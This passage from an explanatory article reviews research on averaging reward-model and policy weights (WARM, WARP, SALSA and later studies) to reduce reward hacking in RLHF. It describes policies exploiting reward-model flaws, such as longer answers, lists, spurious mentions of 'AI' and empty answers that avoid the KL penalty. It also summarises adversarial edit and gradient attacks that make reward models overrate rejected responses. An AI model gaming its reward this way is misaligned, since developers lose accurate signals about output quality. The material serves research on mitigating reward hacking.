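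To test the reward models on unfamiliar text, the team assembled 92,000 pairs of summaries from various PaLM-XS models. Some of these models were only pretrained, some were also fine-tuned, and some were trained with reinforcement learning as well. The control model ranked 80.1% of the pairs correctly. In the main comparisons, which used two reward models, the individual models, their weight average and their ensemble all scored between about 75.8% and 76.5%. Averaging two reward models therefore improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, although the gains under optimization were much larger than one would expect from this difference.

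### The test with swapped labels

The team next examined how averaging affects reward models trained on data with mistakes. They swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in 25% of the training pairs and trained new reward models on the altered data. The swaps were random, so a model could reproduce a wrong label only by memorizing something particular to that pair. Accuracy on the swapped pairs, scored against the wrong labels, therefore measures memorization, and lower is better.

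In the main example, the two members had the same settings and saw the data in different orders. Their average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the members did individually, and fewer than the ensemble did. Ramé and colleagues repeated the comparison with other pairs of members and found a consistent pattern:

- On training pairs with swapped labels, the averaged model matched the wrong label less often than the ensemble, by up to about six percentage points.
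- On training pairs with correct labels, it was slightly less accurate than the ensemble.
- On held-out pairs of the familiar kind, it was about as accurate or slightly better.
- On unfamiliar summaries it was more accurate, by two points at most.

One would expect this pattern if averaging weakens whatever only some runs learn, as in the toy model where a feature's weight is the square of the share of runs that learn it. All the runs trained on the same wrong labels, but each memorized them differently.

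The effect was limited. In the main example, the models still matched between about 45% and 49% of the wrong labels. A model that had memorized none of them would match roughly a quarter, since these models ranked about 77% of held-out pairs correctly. So even the averaged model had memorized many of the wrong labels. Swapping the labels also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar summaries from about 76% to about 71%, and averaging two members recovered less than one point of that loss.

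Averaging should also handle random swaps better than other labelling mistakes. If the labeller had favoured the longer summary whenever it was unsure, every run could have learned the same rule. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that when every model being averaged relies mainly on length, the averaged model probably will too.

### Best-of-N selection

The first optimizer they tried was best-of-N. A PaLM model generated 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and T5, an older Google language model, generated 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. Each reward model selected the summary it scored highest from every set, and the control model scored the selected summaries. The standard formula gives a KL divergence of about 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

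The averaged models' choices had a higher control reward than the choices of the two best single members or a two-member ensemble, and averaging six members worked better than averaging two. The advantage was modest. With T5's summaries, the control reward ranged from roughly 3 to 7 as the number of candidates grew, and the six-member average finished at most about 0.35 above the best single member. When the reward models had trained on swapped labels, the advantage reached about 0.6. This fits the theory, since averaging helped more when the training labels contained more random mistakes for the members to memorize.

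PaLM-L also compared the selected summaries in pairs. The averaged model's choice won up to 92.5% of comparisons with a randomly chosen summary. Most of that advantage comes from using a reward model at all, because every reward model in the experiment easily beat random choice. Comparisons between reward models are more informative. With correct labels, the summaries chosen by the single models, the ensemble and the two-member average won about 38% to 50% of comparisons with those chosen by the six-member average. With swapped labels, the range extended down to about 30%.

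The second most accurate individual reward model on the 92,000 pairs chose better T5 summaries than the most accurate one. A developer who picks a single reward model by its accuracy can therefore miss a better one, and averaging reduces the dependence on that choice.

The summaries kept improving as N rose to 1,000, so the search was never strong enough to make them worse. The test is therefore weaker evidence about reward hacking than about ordinary selection. The results don't show at what N quality would peak in a longer search, or how far averaging would move that peak.

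In another best-of-N experiment, the control model labelled the training pairs, as in the set-up of Gao and colleagues, so the control reward was correct by definition. The averaged models again did better than single members and the two-member ensemble, but only by about 0.1. Ramé and colleagues noticed that labels from the control model changed how much the members differed from each other, so they preferred the labels from PaLM-L for their main experiments.

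### Reinforcement learning

The more demanding test used reinforcement learning. The team trained a separate policy for each reward model (single member, ensemble or average), always from the same starting model. Like Stiennon and colleagues, they penalized the policy for moving away from that model. They set the penalty strength, $\alpha$, to 0.003 for reward models trained with correct labels and 0.01 for those trained with swapped labels.

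The study's greatest strength is that it tests a direct attack. The policy trained against the averaged model received that model's scores throughout training, so it could learn to exploit any weakness it found.

The main plots show the control reward against the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. Each curve rises to a peak and then falls as reward hacking sets in. At a given divergence, the summaries from the policy trained against an average of six reward models received a higher control reward than those from the policy trained against an average of two, which scored higher than those from policies trained against single models. With more models in the average, the fall also came later in training. The ordering was the same when the reward models were trained on swapped labels.

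The delay in reward hacking, measured in training steps, could occur because averaging makes the scores flatter, as it does in the toy model of features. With $\alpha$ fixed, flatter scores would make the KL penalty relatively stronger, so the policy would move more slowly and hack the reward later. But a flatter reward alone should not improve the summaries at equal KL divergence, and the plots against divergence show that the averaged models still led to better summaries.

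Averaging ten members instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the peak did not rise because the last four members, although they added variety, were individually less accurate. Diminishing returns may also have contributed. In the toy model, a flaw that 10% of runs learn has an expected weight of 0.055 with two members, 0.025 with six and 0.019 with ten, so most of the reduction has happened by the sixth member.

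Averaging also lowered the best value for the penalty strength, $\alpha$, because a policy could move further from its start before the quality of its summaries suffered. The team trained policies with $\alpha$ at 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01, against both the six-member average and the best single member. A high value kept the policy so close to its start that it learned too little, and a low value let it drift very far. At 0.001, the control reward eventually dropped below zero for some of the reward models in the wider comparison.

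#### The 79.4% result

In the study's best-known result, PaLM-L preferred one policy's summaries to another's in 79.4% of comparisons. The preferred policy had trained for 3,500 steps against the six-member average, and the other for 3,000 steps against the most accurate single member. According to slides by Ramé and colleagues, the six-member policy's control reward peaked at step 3,500. The result therefore can't be explained by the other policy having trained for much longer and collapsed.

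Compared with the starting model, the policy trained against the average won 99.8% of the time and the one trained against a single reward model won 98.5%. Both figures are close to the maximum, so the head-to-head comparison better shows the difference between the two policies. No other policy in the experiment beat the policy trained against the six-member average at step 3,500.

The delay is useful because developers must decide when to stop training and cannot detect reward hacking from the reward model's own score. Policies trained with averaged reward models beat the single-model reference over a wide range of steps, even when only two models were averaged. A developer who stopped somewhat too late would therefore lose less performance.

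### Comparison with ensembles

The ensembles in these experiments had only two members, because running more reward models at every training step would have required too much computation. The policy trained against the ensemble still showed early reward hacking and had a much lower control reward than the policy trained against a two-member weight average. The gap is surprising because the two methods had nearly the same accuracy on the 92,000 pairs. Ramé and colleagues attribute the weight average's advantage to less memorization.

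The paper does not compare the two methods at six members, and a six-member ensemble might have matched the six-member average. The published curves do show that an averaged model can outperform a single reward model while using the same amount of computation during reinforcement learning. The evidence that averaging weights is a better defence than averaging scores is weaker, because it comes from one small ensemble and the paper does not report how much the curves vary between repeated runs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later found no significant difference between the two methods except at intermediate KL divergence, though their members had trained on different data.

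Ramé and colleagues point out that an ensemble shows when its members disagree and can also combine reward models with different architectures and pretraining. This diversity should reduce the errors that the members share.

### How far the results extend

PaLM-L labelled the training data and also compared the finished summaries, so a high win rate shows that PaLM-L prefers a policy's summaries. The win rates are therefore a better measure of how faithfully a reward model passes on its labeller's preferences than of whether people would like the summaries. Lee and colleagues trained a policy on the same task with AI labels and a similar algorithm, and asked people to compare its summaries with those of the starting model. People preferred the trained policy 71% of the time, compared with the 98.5% win rate that PaLM-L gave the single-model policy in the later study. The policies and reward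 models were not identical, but the gap suggests that PaLM-L's win rates may greatly overstate the improvement human readers would see.

Lee and colleagues also noticed some odd patterns in the output of policies trained on AI labels. Several summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post had asked no such question. They did not establish how common this was or what caused it. But if the labeller tends to favour such endings, every reward model in an average would learn to reward them, and a judge that uses the same model as the labeller would not penalise them. The control reward offers a partly independent check, because the control model was larger than the reward models and was pretrained separately. But it also belonged to the PaLM family and may share some of its preferences.

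The optimization experiments covered one task, with reward models of about 1 billion parameters. In the final version of the paper, Ramé and colleagues added a check on Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. Two reward models trained on both datasets could be averaged without loss of accuracy. They also averaged one reward model trained only for helpfulness with another trained only for harmlessness, and the averaged model handled both criteria. They measured only accuracy and trained no policy against the averaged models, so the check adds evidence of linear mode connectivity in dialogue but none about reward hacking.

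Google later used the method outside summarization. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained its open-weight Gemma 3 models partly by reinforcement learning from averaged reward models, which had been trained on human feedback.

Neither optimizer in the 2024 experiments was designed to find worst cases. Even reinforcement learning, the stronger of the two, was set up to raise the average reward over many ordinary posts, with a penalty for unusual text. A policy trained this way tends to find flaws that raise the reward on many posts and that it can reach through small changes to normal writing. An attacker with access to the weights could instead follow the averaged model's gradients towards the single most overrated piece of text, however strange. The experiments don't show whether averaging would make such text harder to find.

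## Later comparisons with ensembles, more data and adversarial training

The first results for averaged reward models came from one team and one summarization task. In the most thorough later comparison, averaging did about as well as an ensemble, and neither clearly improved on a single reward model trained on the newest preference data. Research on ensembles suggests that the benefit is limited partly because models must share their pretraining to be averaged, so they probably share many errors.

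### Reward models from successive rounds

Wolf and colleagues studied iterated training, in which developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them, and train the policy again. The new comparisons should expose the reward model flaws that the previous policy exploited. They ran four rounds on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied all the preference labels and served as the control reward, so its scores were correct by definition. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, so chance differences between runs are easier to rule out than in the WARM experiments.

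Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, so by the fourth round the team could train four reward models, one on each round's comparisons. They tried using only the latest reward model, averaging the four models' scores, taking the lowest of the four scores, and averaging the four models' weights. They also tried training a single reward model on all the comparisons.

In the first round, the control reward dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence under every method of combining data or reward models. Pooling the comparisons worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Weight averaging and ensembling gave similar results except at intermediate divergences, and neither clearly beat the latest reward model alone. The weight-averaged and pooled reward models used the same comparisons, so in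 this experiment combining the data before training worked better than combining the models afterwards. Pooling requires more training each round, but the pooled reward model takes no more compute to run than any other single model.

This is not a direct replication of WARM. Ramé and colleagues trained every member on the same comparisons, so most differences between members arose by chance during training. Wolf and colleagues trained each member on the outputs of a different policy, so later members could learn things that earlier ones could not. Suppose only the fourth reward model has learned to penalize a trick that the third policy discovered. In the toy model of features, that penalty has a weight of 1 in the latest reward model, 1/4 in the ensemble and 1/16 in the weight average. Averaging would then remove much of what the latest model had learned from the new comparisons.

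Averaging may also have been at a disadvantage because Wolf and colleagues started their reward models with a randomly initialized final layer. The WARM team had instead initialized that layer by linear probing, and their averages did not always match ensembles without this step.

Increasing the size of the reward models from 70 million to 160 million parameters helped the ensembles most, whether they used the mean or the lowest score, and by the fourth round their results approached those of pooling. Even so, some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every method, and most methods gained little after the third.

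Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the policy's weights. They started each round from a point on the straight line between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights, instead of restarting from the original model. On average, policies trained this way improved from round to round, while policies that continued from the previous round's final weights did not recover from early overoptimization. But averaging did not rescue the runs that had overoptimized most strongly. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable, because it discarded whatever the policy had learned to exploit.

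### Why shared pretraining limits averaging

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined whether ensembles resist reward hacking better when their members differ in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds. This produced 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and keeping news summaries consistent with the article.

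The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on outputs that one of them had selected. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, its average score rose by 2.21. The average rose by 1.96 under reward models with the same pretraining and by only 1.68 under those with different pretraining.

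The difference between 2.21 and 1.68 is overrating that other reward models can detect. They detect about 47% of it even when they share the selecting model's pretraining, and the rest only when they do not. The same calculation from the published scores gives the following shares for the other sizes and for the assistant task.

| Size of reward model | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
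|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 27% | 36% |
| 770 million parameters | 29% | 48% |
| 3 billion parameters | 47% | 59% |

The models in an average can differ only in fine-tuning, so these shares give a rough idea of how much averaging could reduce the detectable overrating. The shares grow with model size, which is encouraging for averaging larger reward models, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend. The calculation leaves out any error that all 25 models make.

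Eisenstein and colleagues then built two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. In one kind, each model came from a different pretraining run. In the other, all five were fine-tuned from a single pretrained model. With the largest reward models, the summary that a single reward model chose as the best of 64 beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of fine-tunes and 90.0% for an ensemble with different pretraining. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it could share some of the reward models' errors. When PaLM 2, which had not seen the preference data, judged the summaries instead, the ensembles with different pretraining still did significantly better. On the assistant task, both kinds of ensemble beat single reward models but did not differ significantly from each other.

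Under reinforcement learning, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble depended on the size of the reward models. With 770 million parameters, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the control reward for summaries from 1.51 to 1.43 under a single reward model. It fell from 1.66 to 1.56 under the mean score of five fine-tunes, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 when the five had different pretraining. With 220 million parameters, it fell in all three cases. With 3 billion, both kinds of ensemble reached about 2.36 at the weaker penalty, compared with 1.73 for a single reward model. At that size, different pretraining gave almost no advantage to ensembles that used the mean score, but it still helped those that used the median.

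Different pretraining did not end reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits that policies developed under the ensemble and under its individual members alike:

- On the assistant task, about half of the replies became lists. Only about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

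In their explanation, optimization moves the policy's outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Weight averaging cannot use diversity in pretraining, the more effective kind in these experiments, because the models being averaged must share a pretrained model. Even in WARM's Baklava variation, all the starting checkpoints came from one pretraining run. Adding more fine-tuned models to the average cannot remove an error that they all inherit from that run.

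One argument for averaging is that it suppresses the remaining differences more strongly than an ensemble does. In the toy model, if a flaw arises during fine-tuning in 20% of runs, whatever their pretraining, then with many members its weight is 0.2 in either kind of ensemble and 0.04 in the weight average. If instead 20% of pretraining runs produce the flaw and all their fine-tunes inherit it, an average built on one pretraining run has a 20% chance of containing the flaw at full strength. An ensemble drawn from many pretraining runs contains it at a weight of about 0.2, which is safer if a flaw has to be strong before it is worth exploiting.

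WARM's experiment with swapped labels supports the reply for errors that arise in fine-tuning. Wolf and colleagues' results show no corresponding advantage under optimization, but the models they combined had trained on different data. Neither study compared a weight average with an ensemble of differently pretrained models.

Developers could also combine the two methods by averaging the weights of the fine-tunes from each pretraining run, then using the mean score of the resulting models. With five pretraining runs and five fine-tunes of each, they would run five reward models instead of 25. Averaging the weights would reduce the errors from fine-tuning, and the ensemble would reduce the errors from pretraining. The main cost would be the extra pretraining, which is probably too expensive for large models unless suitable pretrained models already exist.

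### A bias that every member learns

Members can also share an error because they train on the same preference data. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (*Alignment Tampering*, 2026) tested WARM on such an error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model so that, for some prompts, its good answers tended to mention "AI", relevant or not, and its poor answers did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human labellers produced a similar pattern.

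When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on the pairs gave the answer with "AI" the higher score in 77% of such cases. The labels recorded only which answer was better, so the reward model learned to reward the word along with quality.

Reinforcement learning against an averaged reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from about 19% to 100%, the same final level as with an ordinary reward model. The share rose more slowly with two other methods, reaching at most 59% with InfoRM, which limits the information that a reward model can use, and 67% with RRM, which adds training pairs designed to separate quality from irrelevant features. Policies trained with InfoRM and RRM also improved less, beating the starting policy in 64% and 70% of comparisons respectively, compared with more than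 90% for the policy trained against the averaged model. The averaged reward model had learned the labellers' standard of quality well, but it had also learned the accompanying bias towards answers that mention AI.

Some of the increase would probably occur even with a reward model without this bias. Hahm and colleagues also used best-of-N selection with four outside reward models, all of which tended to score answers that mentioned AI lower than similar answers that didn't. The bias still increased, because this policy's better answers usually contained the word. The 100% figure therefore overstates the damage caused by errors in the averaged reward model.

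In the WARM experiments, by contrast, averaging gave some protection even with 25% of the labels swapped at random. In a separate test with an ordinary reward model, Hahm and colleagues found that training on data with a consistent bias in just 5% of the pairs amplified that bias about as much as training on their original dataset did. How much averaging helps with flawed preference data may therefore depend more on whether the flaws follow a pattern than on how many there are.

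Collecting fresh comparisons, the approach that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, was also slow to help here. In the second and third rounds of retraining, the policy still moved rapidly towards mentioning AI in every answer. The increase slowed in the fourth round and was much smaller in the fifth, but by then the quality of the answers was improving more slowly too. In most of the new pairs, both answers mentioned AI, so the pairs diluted the bias in the dataset without training the reward model to ignore the word.

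### Smaller ensembles and merged experts

Comparisons with ensembles also depend on how much computation each method may use. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning, which used one reward model, with training on an ensemble of three that lowered the score when its members disagreed. They made the members smaller than the single reward model to control the total number of parameters. The ensemble did worse than the single model in all four experiments on Reddit summaries. With the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, its policy beat human-written summaries in 6.1% of comparisons, against 21.0% for the policy trained with one reward model. The ensemble did better in both experiments on AlpacaFarm.

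The members' small size does not fully explain the poor result, because larger members did not improve it for the Pythia model. But under such a limit, averaging allows each member to be as large as the single reward model, an advantage that these experiments did not test.

Ono and colleagues obtained much better results from a single reward model by changing how the policy used the model's scores. For each response, they calculated how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the response's score across the average for its group. They then reduced, and sometimes reversed, the influence of responses that needed only a small change. This raised the Pythia policy's win rate from 21.0% to 60.0%. An averaged reward model also has a final layer, so developers could use the two methods together.

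Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried to get the benefit of several reward models from a single training run. They started with one fine-tuned model and made eight copies, called experts, of the feed-forward block, a part of each layer that processes every token separately. One expert was active for every token, and a small router chose two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preference data, they merged the eight experts into one block with a weighted average, so the finished reward model was the same size as the original.

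Unlike most later studies, this one compared its method directly with WARM. With TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, policies trained against the merged reward model generally reached a higher control reward than those trained against WARM when four or six routed experts had been active. They also generally did better than policies trained against ensembles of four reward models. The control reward still fell after its peak, so merging the experts reduced reward hacking but did not stop it.

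The comparison is weaker evidence about the best version of WARM. Fu and Xue averaged only three reward models, which differed in learning rate, while Ramé and colleagues got their strongest results by averaging six or more with more varied training. In the toy model, a flaw that 10% of runs learn has an expected weight of 0.04 in a three-member average and 0.025 in a six-member one. The reward models were also weak. The ordinary one ranked only 44.6% of helpfulness pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, and the best merged one managed 57.6%. The control model had trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

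In a separate test judged by GPT-4.1 nano, the policy trained with six active experts beat the policy trained on the mean score of four reward models in 22.0% of comparisons, lost in 17.6% and tied in the rest. The policy trained with four active experts won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. These comparisons did not include WARM. The merged model ran as fast as an ordinary reward model, while the ensemble took about four times as long. Training the merged model took about two hours, compared with one hour for a single reward model and four for the ensemble.

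It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from averaging. In the main experiments, the expert that was always active had a weight of 0.75, and the other seven shared the remaining 0.25. When Fu and Xue lowered the always-active expert's weight to 0.1, all eight had nearly equal weights, at least before a short calibration step. This version, the closest to a plain average, showed clear reward hacking, with the control reward falling as the reward model's own score rose. The change also affected how the experts trained, so the result does not isolate the effect of equal weighting. With six active experts, the merged model reached a higher peak than the unmerged one, but its control reward later declined while the unmerged model's generally kept rising.

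### Training reward models against attacks

In these studies, the optimizer was either a policy in training or a procedure that chose among a policy's outputs. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, used a more demanding test. They edited responses that human or other labellers had rejected, to make the reward model score them above the preferred response. At each step, the search scored 256 edited versions and kept the most promising ones, for up to 512 steps.

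One attack made simple changes such as deleting characters and repeating words. Another used the reward model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, and a third took plausible replacements from a separate language model. A fourth inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and succeeded if the score went up.

The team defended the reward model with adversarial training. They made small edits of these kinds to the responses and penalized the model whenever an edited response scored higher than the original. They also trained it on slightly altered token embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent the text inside the model. The following results are for a reward model with 3 billion parameters, with the average number of search steps in brackets.

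| Attack | Success against the ordinary reward model | Success after combined adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to characters and words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Replacements chosen with gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Replacements proposed by a language model | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |
| Insertion of an unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The defence made most attacks harder but did not stop a persistent attacker. It also did little to stop attacks that used replacements proposed by a language model, which were not part of the training, although these attacks needed more steps. Average accuracy on ordinary preference data fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

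Tamber and colleagues then trained policies against reward models with 8 billion parameters. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy trained against the moderately hardened reward model won 46.3% of comparisons with the policy trained against the ordinary one, and lost 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant. The policies trained against hardened reward models also stayed closer to the starting model. These win rates are much lower than WARM's 79.4%, but the studies used different tasks, models and judges, so the figures don't show which method is better.

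The team compared adversarial training only with an ordinary reward model, not with a weight average or an ensemble. A useful test of averaging would be to run the same attacks directly on an averaged reward model and on each of its members, and count the steps each attack needs. This would show whether averaging removes weaknesses or only moves them, which the experiments with policies cannot determine. The attacks would need to be long, because Tamber and colleagues found that short ones can make a reward model look much more robust than it is.

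## Averaging the trained policies, and use in released models

Developers can also average the policies themselves. Unlike an averaged reward model, which has to withstand optimization, an averaged policy is made from policies that have already been optimized, so the question is how much of their reward hacking it inherits.

### Why an average might lose some exploits

Suppose two policies start from the same weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$ and train against the same reward model, but see the prompts in a different order. Both learn to answer questions more fully, but one also learns to open every reply with a compliment, and the other learns to end with a long list of caveats. If the weight changes $\delta_m = \theta_m - \theta_{\text{init}}$ for each policy $m$ are small, a linear approximation like the one for reward models implies that the averaged policy's output is roughly the mean of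 the members' outputs. Averaging then preserves the tendency to give fuller answers, which both policies learned, and roughly halves the tendencies to add compliments and caveats.

The argument's weak point is that the policies share a reward model. If that model overrates long answers, training rewards every policy for writing them, and the averaged policy will probably write them too.

### The three kinds of averaging in WARP

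In *WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies), Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) averaged weights at three points in the training of a policy. The same Google DeepMind group produced WARM. For WARP, they trained Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model, on conversation prompts, usually for 9,000 steps.

The first kind of averaging changes the KL penalty. Normally the penalty compares the policy with its fixed starting model. In WARP, it compares the policy with a moving average of the policy's own weights, which changes a little at every step:

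$$\theta_{\text{ema}} \leftarrow 0.99\,\theta_{\text{ema}} + 0.01\,\theta_{\text{policy}}.$$

This average trails the policy by about 100 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it can go. With the usual fixed model, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 with a penalty strength of 0.1, and at about −0.46 with a strength of 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose very quickly, largely through reward hacking, and the KL divergence reached the cut-off of 200 after about 1,000 steps. The moving average let the reward keep rising, and gave a higher reward than the fixed model at most levels of divergence. Its drawback as a defence is that it removes the fixed limit on drift that normally restrains reward hacking.

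The second kind merges policies from independent runs, which differed only in the order of the prompts. Ramé and colleagues did not take a plain mean here. They used spherical interpolation, which for two policies gives

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{init}} + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2,$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, measured separately in each layer. The angle was close to 90°. At the midpoint, $\lambda = 1/2$, both coefficients are then about 0.71, compared with 0.5 in a plain mean. The merged policy therefore lies about 1.4 times as far from the start as the plain mean does.

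Under the linear approximation above, spherical merging reduces a habit that only one policy learned to 0.71 of its strength and increases a habit that both learned equally to 1.41 times its strength. It could therefore make a shared exploit stronger than it was in either member. This is consistent with the measurements, in which spherical merging raised the reward above that of both members and slightly raised the KL divergence, while plain averaging mainly lowered the divergence and improved the reward less.

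Merging more policies, up to five, gave better combinations of reward and divergence. The runs seem to need to be independent, because the results did not improve when the team averaged four late checkpoints from a single run before the next step.

The third kind moves the merged policy part of the way back towards its start:

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{init}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{merged}}.$$

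The team usually chose $\eta = 0.3$, which keeps 30% of the change in the model's weights. As $\eta$ decreased, the divergence fell almost in proportion and the reward fell by less, so the models along this line had higher reward at a given divergence than the policies did during training.

The whole procedure can then start again from the interpolated model. The team ran five rounds with two policies in each. The reward at a given divergence improved in every round, though by less in the later ones.

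### Less exploitation or a better score

These curves do not show whether WARP's policies exploit the reward model less, because the reward they plot comes from the same model that the policies trained against. A procedure that exploited that model more efficiently would also produce a higher curve. The WARM experiments had a larger control model, but for WARP, Ramé and colleagues used their largest reward model, so they had no larger one to check it with. They acknowledge that the reward model's scores match human preferences only while the policy stays near its starting point.

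Comparing policies at equal KL divergence does not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues had already advised against such comparisons between different optimizers. WARP also lowers the divergence after training has ended, so two policies with the same divergence may have undergone very different amounts of optimization.

Reward models often prefer longer answers, which policies can exploit. The policies' answers grew longer as the divergence rose, and at the same divergence, the third round's policy wrote longer answers than the first round's. Merging did not remove this exploit, and repeating the procedure seems to have strengthened it, as one would expect if every run learned it.

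The team also trained a policy with a penalty of 0.0005 times the length of the answer, and its answers became much shorter. Merging this policy with one trained without the penalty reduced the length bias and improved the trade-off between reward and divergence. Averaging reduced the length exploit once one of the two policies lacked it, but somebody had to notice the exploit before training that policy.

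Comparing the policies' answers to held-out prompts with those of two Mistral AI models gave some evidence that the policies really improved. A much better answer counted 1.5, a better one 1, a slightly better one 0.5 and a tie 0, with the same values subtracted for worse answers.

| Policy | Mean score against Mistral 7B v2 | Mean score against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single run with the moving average | 0.16 | 0.07 |
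| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The scores stopped rising after the third round, although the reward curves kept improving. This is consistent with early overoptimization, but the differences between the last three rounds are tiny and the paper gives no error estimates for them. Three rounds took 46,000 training steps in total, compared with 9,000 for a standard single run, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training.

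The third-round policy scored higher than Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release, on all six benchmarks tested. It got 66.8% on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), compared with 55.6% for Gemma, and 57.6% on the broad knowledge test MMLU, compared with 56.4%. These questions have fixed answers, so a policy can't raise its scores by exploiting a reward model's flaws. But Gemma 1.1 is a separate release rather than a version of WARP without merging, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

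A cleaner test would take a merged policy and a single policy that score equally on the reward model used in training, and have people or an independent control model rate both. If the merged policy were rated higher, less of its score than the single policy's would be due to exploitation.

### An averaged reference model

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, averaged the reference model for the KL penalty but not the policy itself. They fine-tuned two copies of a language model on the same conversations with different random seeds. The policy started from one copy, and the penalty measured its distance from the average of the two. Their baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the usual penalty.

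Before any reinforcement learning, the average scored higher with the reward model than either copy. With three copies, the reward was highest near the middle of the triangle between them. Chegini and colleagues concluded that the policy should search around the average.

GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers of the trained policies. The table gives SALSA's win rate against PPO, with a tie counting as half a win.

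| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.5% | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 57.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |

SALSA did better in all nine comparisons, but by small margins and with many ties. For Llama 2 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, it won 102, lost 62 and tied 335. By a simple sign test on the published wins and losses, five of the nine differences are significant at the 5% level. The gains were smallest on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training preferences.

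The averaging itself seems to matter. Penalizing the policy's mean distance from the two separate copies did slightly worse than PPO, with win rates of 48.4% and 47.2% on two benchmarks. With only the second copy as the reference, the win rate on Arena-Hard fell to 43.1%. Averaging more copies worked better in a test with Llama 2.

SALSA worked best with an initial penalty strength of 0.01, and PPO with 0.2. PPO produced gibberish at 0.01, so the averaged reference allowed a penalty 20 times weaker without the policy collapsing. This is the result most relevant to exploitation, and it looks like some protection against overoptimization. But the evidence is thin, because the paper gives only one response as an example of the collapse and includes no control reward.

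SALSA also introduced a new exploit, in which the policy's answers shrank towards zero length under a strong KL penalty. An empty answer has a KL divergence of zero from any reference, so a policy can avoid the penalty by not answering. PPO is probably less prone to this because its policy starts at the reference, where there is no penalty, while SALSA's policy starts some distance from its averaged reference and can gain from shorter answers immediately.

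Both methods date from 2024. In 2025, Wolf and colleagues found that interpolating back towards the starting weights did not rescue strongly overoptimized runs, but that it was considerably more useful with a larger reward model. This may be because policies trained against a larger reward model overoptimize less in the first place, which would mean that interpolation works best when there is less reward hacking to undo.

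### Use in Google's Gemma models

Google based the reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 on "improved versions" of WARM, WARP and BOND, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* of March 2025. BOND trains a policy to imitate best-of-N selection. The Gemma 3 models have between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Google did not explain the improvements, so it is unclear which of WARP's three kinds of averaging it kept, or how many policies and reward models it averaged.

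Averaged reward models were only one source of reward for Gemma 3. Google also scored code by running it and mathematics by checking the answer. A policy can still exploit weak code tests, but it cannot earn these rewards merely by writing in a style that a reward model overrates. If Gemma 3 shows little reward hacking, these checks may explain this as much as the averaging does.

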